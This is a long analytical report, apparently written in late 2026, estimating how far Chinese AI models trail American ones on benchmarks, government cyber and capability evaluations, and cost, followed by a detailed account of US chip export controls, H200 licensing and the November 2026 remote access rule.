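| AI Index | March 2026 | best Chinese and best American model | Arena ratings | 1,464 and 1,503 |
| Hindustan Times | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Western models | Artificial Analysis | about 4 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
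| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | open-weight models and the frontier | not given | 3 to 6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model | LiveBench | 81.1 and 83.4 |
| Artificial Analysis, in kv.by | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | Artificial Analysis | 55 and 58 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis, revised | 47 and 65 |
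| Barry | by November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

Most estimates of the gap in months fall between about four and seven. The exception, at just over one month, comes from Artificial Analysis's July index, whose weighting favoured Kimi K3's strengths. The ECI is the better measure of general capability because it covers a wider range of tests and its designers do not choose how much each one counts.

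Chinese labs can also improve quickly in the skills they choose. Kimi K3 scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to kv.by. Three months later, K3.1 Pro reached 65.7% with the same architecture and much more training. If Moonshot's own figures hold up, the lag in command-line work became much smaller in one release, while the lag in other skills may have barely changed. The size of the gain in a combined index would therefore depend on how many tests of this kind it includes.

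The measured gap also depends on the age of the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that a single set of benchmarks is the wrong way to compare models over several years. Scores on old tests bunch together near the maximum, while new tests usually cover what the leading labs have just made possible, so trailing labs do badly on them at first. K3's 13% on Terminal-Bench fits this pattern. Replacing old tests with new ones therefore tends to widen the measured gap, as happened in November, even if the labs' relative position is unchanged.

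Training for published tests can also make a model score higher than its ability warrants. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi treats an open-weight model's benchmark scores as an upper limit on its quality. He estimates that GLM-5.2 is four to seven months behind, but this excludes its missing features, its weaker performance on unfamiliar tasks and the most powerful American models.

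Håvard Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found a lag of four to six months on public tests before GLM-5.2 came out, and nearly double that on private ones. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, has estimated the lag at eight months. If these estimates are right, every figure in the table that relies mainly on public tests is probably too low.

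Release timing explains much of the remaining spread between estimates. Hindustan Times, scaling01 and Bloomberg Intelligence made theirs shortly after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is shortest. By Epoch AI's method, the lag was 4.4 months when Kimi K3 was released and would have grown to 7.6 months by 22 October, the day before K3.1 Pro appeared, if no other Chinese model had beaten K3 by then. Estimates of five months in July and seven or eight in October could therefore both be correct, even if the pace of Chinese research had not changed.

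### What people in the industry say

Leading figures in the industry mostly give estimates in the same range. In its V4 technical report, DeepSeek put its own models three to six months behind the frontier. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has put the lag at six months. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said only that it is a matter of months. A former White House AI chief quoted by 聯合新聞網 in June thought the American lead might have narrowed to between six and nine months.

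People inside AI companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have reasons to slant their answers. DeepSeek sells access to its models, so it has no reason to exaggerate how far behind they are, and an admission that they trail is credible. American executives can cite a close Chinese rival to argue against regulation or for tighter chip controls, but they can also cite a long lead to win over customers and investors. It is hard to say which way this biases any one remark. Company insiders' figures are also not independent of the published estimates, since insiders read the same leaderboards as everyone else.

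David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, went further in late June and said GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 June the Trump administration had barred non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone, so Sacks was comparing GLM-5.2 with the second rank of American models. Even among those, he placed it "just a tick below" Claude Opus 4.8. He made the comparison while arguing against measures that slow American companies down, Geo News reported.

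Elon Musk and Tang Jie, the co-founder of Z.ai, disagreed publicly about how long China would take to match Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Musk, whose company xAI competes with both Anthropic and the Chinese labs, expected China to match it in early 2027, which implied a lag of about seven months or more. Tang replied that it would not take that long, implying a lag of less than seven months. Shen (2026) reported the exchange on 22 June in *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*.

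Tang was right by one measure, although the model came from Moonshot rather than Z.ai. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four and a half months after Fable 5, only three models scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index, and none of them was a Fable model. The ECI doesn't yet show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Fable 5. Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind Fable 5 in Epoch AI's September table, so K3.1 Pro would need to score about 5 points higher than K3 to match it.

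## What government evaluators and unpublished tests show

Most of the estimates so far rest on publicly available test questions. These questions end up in the web text that labs use for pre-training, sometimes with the answers, so a model may remember a solution instead of working it out. Labs can also train models on thousands of similar tasks, which raises scores on that type of task more than it improves ability elsewhere.

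Practice distorts the measured lag only if one side does more of it. If American and Chinese models all gain five points, their order and release dates stay the same, so the lag does too. But suppose a Chinese model is as skilled as an American model released eight months earlier, and extra practice raises its public test score to match an American model released two months earlier. The public test then gives a lag of two months, while a secret test of the same skill gives eight.

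Outsiders can't check secret tests for faulty questions, and a test is fully secret only if the evaluator runs every model on its own machines. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the agency downloaded the Chinese models and ran them itself but queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions left CAISI's systems only when it tested the American models. If an American company had trained on those questions, its models would have an unfair advantage, although there is no sign that any did.

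### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It found the model about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The choice of tests therefore accounts for about six of the eight months. DeepSeek wrote that it was three to six months behind, a larger gap than its own benchmark results suggested.

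CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (secret) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
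| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All domains | CAISI's combined rating | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 Pro did worst on three of these. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hard hacking exercises. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a later set of ARC-AGI puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation does not publish the semi-private questions, although a few outside parties may have seen them.

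Like the ECI, the combined rating is based on item response theory, but CAISI uses a simpler version that gives each task a difficulty but no slope. The Elo formula then gives a model's chance of solving a task, treating the task as the opponent. V4 Pro would solve a task with a difficulty of 800 half the time, Opus 4.6 about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To estimate the lag, CAISI fitted ratings for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones, and drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models.

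CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also chose how to weight them, giving each domain equal weight and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. As a result, V4 Pro's three worst results carry half the total weight of the nine benchmarks in the table, and ARC-AGI-2 alone carries a fifth. An evaluator who cared mainly about science would have found V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6.

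### Can anyone check the result?

DeepSeek cannot inspect the questions behind two of its three worst results, which is a fair reason for scepticism. CAISI also has an interest in the results, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on chips. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

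CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so anyone with enough hardware can download V4 Pro and the exercises and repeat the test. V4 Pro scored 32% on it, 14 points behind Opus 4.6 and 39 behind GPT-5.5, though CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the exercises. The gaps were similar on the secret benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation, not to the US government. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so a faulty installation of V4 Pro is unlikely.

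PortBench still cannot be checked, but it accounts for only a tenth of the total weight of the nine benchmarks, so the eight-month figure does not depend on it alone.

The result on CTF-Archive-Diamond also weakens the idea that secrecy makes the gap look larger. That test is public but hard, and V4 Pro did badly on it, while doing well on public tests that are nearly saturated. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench both test programming, but besides differing in secrecy, the first involves repairing existing software and the second writing a whole program. CAISI's results therefore can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of harder tasks. Measuring how much Chinese labs gain from practice would require two sets of questions of the same type and difficulty, one public and one secret.

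### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months.

Chinese labs' apparent two-month gain between April and June may reflect a difference in which tests were reported. The published results for GLM-5.2 omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been far behind, and leaving out a test on which a model does poorly shortens the estimated lag even if capability has not improved. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6.

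The same evaluation shows that the set-up can change a model's ranking. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. The leading models are only a few points apart on these tests, so an evaluator who skipped the prompt would have ranked GLM-5.2 clearly behind them.

Kimi K3 has only a narrower study, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared a week after Moonshot released the model. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

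The study doesn't estimate the lag in months, but the earlier scores allow a lower limit. CAISI had measured 57% for Claude Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, and Anthropic announced that model on 7 April. The American frontier had therefore passed Kimi K3's level at least 100 days before K3's release, a lag of more than three months in this skill. The two sets of scores are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first and 24% in the second, but that three-point difference is much smaller than the one between 32% and 57%.

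CAISI does not appear to have published an estimate of the overall lag for Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro or any later Chinese model. Cyber tests of K3.1 Pro will be harder to interpret because, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI and its British counterpart switched off the external safeguards of the American models they tested, so they measured more capability than the public can use.

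### The British cyber study

The July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, tested two different things.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 need some technical background, and the hardest eight normally need at least ten years of experience in security. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text that a model reads or writes). At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

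Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets the second result a little differently, placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. That would make the lag five to eight months and bring the British result closer to CAISI's. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the comparison.

The second part used simulated computer networks. The test that AISI describes in most detail is a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Kimi K3 later reached step 17 on average in the same network and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5.

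AISI's headline range of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results from the two parts. V4-Pro did worse in the network attack. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best American models in cybersecurity, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of these tests. The number of completed steps also does not show whether a model stalled because it could not carry out the next attack or because it lost track of a long plan.

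The institute found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity narrowed. It warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest that open-weight models had not matched those jumps by July.

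AISI also says that its findings do not carry over to other abilities, so they cannot confirm CAISI's overall figure, even if the numbers look similar. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a general lag of four to eight months for open models, but it took that range from other organisations' data.

### How the lag varies by subject

Few subjects have enough test results to set both a lower and an upper limit on the gap. A lower limit alone is often possible, because a Chinese model that scores below an older American one must be behind by at least the time between their releases.

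| Skill | Test | Chinese model | American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics | FrontierMath | Kimi K3 (lower score) | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | more than 7 months |
| Rewriting whole programs | PortBench | GLM-5.2 (42%) | Opus 4.6 (60%), February 2026 | more than 4 months |
| Software exploits | ExploitBench | Kimi K3 (32%) | Mythos Preview (57%), April 2026 | more than 3 months |
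| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | DeepSeek V4 Pro (46%) | Opus 4.6 (63%), February 2026 | more than 2 months |
| Efficient code for AI chips | KernelBench | Kimi K3 (about level) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | about 1 month |

Even within one subject, such as mathematics, the lag depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, but these consist of advanced high-school problems, which are now too easy to separate the best models. On FrontierMath, which still separates them, even Kimi K3 was far behind, though it is newer than V4 Pro and stronger on most tests.

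The ARC-AGI-2 limit is low only because Opus 4.6 was the oldest American model in CAISI's table, so the true lag may be much longer. CAISI also averaged the results over tasks, which differs from the ARC Prize Foundation's official method, so its percentages can't be compared with those on the foundation's leaderboard. No comparable score for Kimi K3 or a later Chinese model seems to be available.

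Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier in programming. KernelBench tests whether a model can write fast kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on an AI chip. scaling01 places Kimi K3 at the frontier on this test, alongside Claude Fable 5, which came out 37 days before it. A model that writes faster kernels is useful to a lab short of chips because it makes the lab's experiments run faster.

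A kernel is also easy to grade automatically, because a program can check its output and time how fast it runs. Post-training works best on such tasks, so we should expect a trailing lab to catch up on them first.

The evidence that Kimi K3 was near the frontier in coding more generally is weaker. Much of it comes from the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, where Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 notes that these included no tests of cybersecurity or very long documents and no serious mathematics. GLM-5.2 also looked close to the frontier on public coding tests but then scored 42% on PortBench. A PortBench score for Kimi K3 would show whether it has the same weakness.

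### Tokens and cost per task

One model can generate five times as much text as another to solve the same task. Benchmark results seldom include this difference, although it affects how many users a lab can serve with a given stock of chips.

The evidence on how efficiently Chinese models reason is thin and mixed. scaling01 says Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, but gives no figures. In AISI's network attack test, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, but not because it wasted tokens. It had reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and had kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled.

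Costs are better documented. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated the following average costs from the developers' advertised prices:

| Comparison | Chinese model, per task | American model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

These figures can't be converted back into numbers of tokens. DeepSeek charged 240 times as much for a token that V4 Pro writes as for a token of input that its servers have already stored, so the cost depends heavily on the mix of token types. Prices also include profit margins, or losses that a company accepts to win customers. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found a much smaller cost advantage. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

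Token limits affect the capability scores too. CAISI limited each model to 500,000 or 1 million tokens on its programming and hacking tasks, counting an input token as a fraction of an output token. A model that needs more text to solve a task runs out sooner and appears less capable. A limit in dollars would favour the Chinese models. For the price of one attempt by Opus 4.5, a user could pay for about 45 by V4-Pro. The extra attempts help when it is easy to tell which one succeeded.

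### Models that labs have not released

Every lag so far is measured from public dates, but labs use their models internally before announcing them. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01, who reports the dates, cautions that the February version may not have been identical to the one announced. Most people didn't have access to a model of similar ability until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June.

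The correction for such delays is simple in principle:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the ECI was 4.4 to 5.3 months. If OpenAI had GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro ready six weeks before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day it was ready, the lag would be 5.7 to 6.7 months. If Moonshot also waited six weeks, the delays would cancel out.

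Six weeks is probably longer than usual, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview unusually dangerous and at first gave it only to selected organisations. scaling01 suggests that the more thorough safety testing at American labs could add about a month to the gap. A correction of zero to six weeks seems reasonable, with the upper end more plausible for models with dangerous cyber skills.

Models that are still unreleased on the day of measurement lengthen only the forward-looking lag, as does any sudden American jump. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because the law on releasing such models was uncertain.

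Later model releases fit that suspicion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that by the middle of that month Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth place on Artificial Analysis's index, behind new models from four American companies. These releases don't prove the suspicion, since the labs could have finished the models after July.

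Chinese labs also have unreleased models, and much less is known about them. Tom's Hardware mentions that Z.ai postponed releases. The company may not have finished training, or it may have had a finished model but too few chips to serve it to customers. In the second case, public release dates would make Z.ai look further behind than it was. Without internal dates from Chinese labs, the last term in the formula is a guess.

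## What US export rules forbid and allow

The United States restricts AI chip exports to China through licensing rather than an outright ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets performance limits, and exporters need a licence to send China any chip above them. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS refuses nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve some. BIS can therefore open the Chinese market to a chip by changing its review policy while keeping the licence requirement, as it did for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026.

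The controls also cover chips made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan using American technology, and "foreign direct product rules" give BIS authority over foreign goods made with that technology.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

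If the results differ, the highest one counts, according to the official technical note, which GOMSA (2026) reprints. Under the same note, TPP excludes the extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros, which marketing figures often include. Nvidia's advertised speed for the H100, almost 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, assumes that half of the numbers in certain calculations are zeros that the chip can skip.

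A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 mm² of silicon and a density of about 19. BIS added this measure in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise avoid a limit on TPP by using a larger number of smaller chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 mm² has a density of 10. If it were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 2,000, well below a limit of 4,800, but the density of each would still be 10, so a limit on density could still cover them. A designer can reduce density by spreading the same performance over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive.

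### Closing the gaps, 2022 to 2025

The first rules, released on 7 October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's best chip of the time, the A100, met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it could sell them to Chinese companies without a licence.

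The same rules restricted computers containing such chips and some of the tools for making the chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Without the tool controls, China could have bought the tools and made its own equivalents of the chips it could no longer import.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed one, as did any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more. A lower tier covered some less dense chips. BIS also restricted more chip-making tools and extended the chip controls to about 40 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices or data centres were. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement for companies headquartered in China was still in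 force (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*).

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It has as much silicon as the H100, but Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. The lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for slower chips. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it needed no licence.

In December 2024 BIS issued rules targeting what China needed to make its own AI chips. The rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). They extended controls to more tools and software, and to high-bandwidth memory sold separately from a processor, including memory made in South Korea. BIS also put 140 organisations on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to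 sell them American goods.

Many of the tool controls depend on whether a Chinese factory makes advanced chips. As updated in December, the definition of an advanced chip includes processors made with 16/14-nanometre or finer technology, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the densest working memory (Holland & Knight, 2024).

Chinese designers could still order chips from a foreign factory and conceal what the chips were for. TSMC, for instance, had unwittingly made chips that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. A factory must now presume that any advanced processor it makes is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS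 trusts the designer, or if the factory or an approved packaging company certifies that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

The AI Diffusion Rule, from the same month, was much broader. It divided countries into tiers and would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for close allies. Most other countries would each have received a quota of 790 million TPP for three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

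### Permission to sell the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the administration tightened the limits on sales to China by requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales of the chip. TPP had understated the H20's usefulness because it doesn't account for memory. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which makes it well suited to inference. In July the administration reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

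On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The government's share rose to 25%. BIS carried out the decision in January by moving chips below two limits from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) gives the limits as a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Manufacturers' specifications show where the main chips fall:

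| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the administration also wanted to allow, and well below those of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

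The licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. If American customers bought 400,000 H200s, Nvidia could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau combined. An independent US laboratory must test every shipment, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Exports also must not take production capacity away from American buyers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026).

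The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing, before Nvidia sends them on to China. The chips take this route because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials reportedly worried that chips passing through US territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

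### How many H200s reached China

US approval of a chip sale does not mean the chips have been delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to congressional records described in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The records list those orders as not shipped. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. Alibaba asked for roughly 950,000 and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

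Chinese companies also needed their own government's permission to import the chips, and its policy changed several times. In January 2026 officials were planning to allow some H200s for commercial use, but not for the armed forces, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure or state-owned companies. Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Alibaba and ByteDance had told Nvidia they wanted more than 200,000. In March Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) reported that China had given full approval and that Nvidia was restarting production. But by May Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from their government, and Nvidia had not delivered any H200s.

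The first H200 deliveries came in August under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 chips. Each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) says that the first 20,000 could be used only in Hong Kong, so it is unclear how many reached the mainland.

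In early November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was withholding approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the figure to two people familiar with the matter. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each.

Nvidia's accounts are the best check on these numbers. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1% in the previous quarter. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at an assumed price of $25,000 each, the total would be about 96,000, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion at that price, so Nvidia can't have recorded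 most of them as sales to China in those two quarters. Other companies in the supply chain may own them, Nvidia may not yet have booked the sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

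Chinese import policy therefore limited China's supply of H200s more than US export rules did during most of 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping the chips. The Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips and become less dependent on American ones. This policy holds back its AI labs, which need more computing power now.

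American policy remains the tighter limit on Blackwell and newer chips. Selling them directly to China is subject to a presumption of denial, and Trump has repeatedly supported keeping them out of the country.

### The remote access rule

Until November 2026 the controls dealt mainly with who received a chip and where, so a Chinese company could often rent time on a restricted chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. BIS says its rules already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips for such a data centre or used more than half of its capacity. But if a data centre divided its capacity among several Chinese customers, each could stay below that level.

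BIS released an interim final rule on this practice on 16 November and published it three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

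The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. It equals only about 330 B200s, because a B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100.

A company could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 without triggering the new licence requirement, by using fewer chips for longer. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, almost three times the threshold. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, its $5.6 million covered about 2.8 million chip-hours. That is less than two months' work for 2,048 chips, or about five months' for 758, which would stay below the threshold. But V3 is two years old, and frontier labs now use far more computing power.

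An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because linked data centres count as one if they share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, 2026). A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would help with small experiments and serving customers, but training one large model across all the chips would require linking them, and the combined total would then count towards the threshold.

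Operators also have to check who owns the company that signs the contract and whom it serves. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers and keep records of the answers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must presume that it needs a licence. An operator also needs BIS's authorisation to start renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips legally for other customers.

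The threshold applies to inference as well as training, although BIS presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models. The main exemption is for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. ByteDance could use it for TikTok's recommendations but not for a chatbot, because systems that generate text, images or other new content do not qualify. The supplier must send BIS details about the customer and the chips. The exemption is uncertain because the rule's introduction says that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

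Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal there. The licence requirement now covers about 45 countries, up from about 40, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). American companies and their subsidiaries can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the exporter files monthly reports.

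Data centres that already rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 February 2027. So in early December, Chinese labs may still have been using much of their rented capacity legally, although new shipments to those data centres already needed licences.

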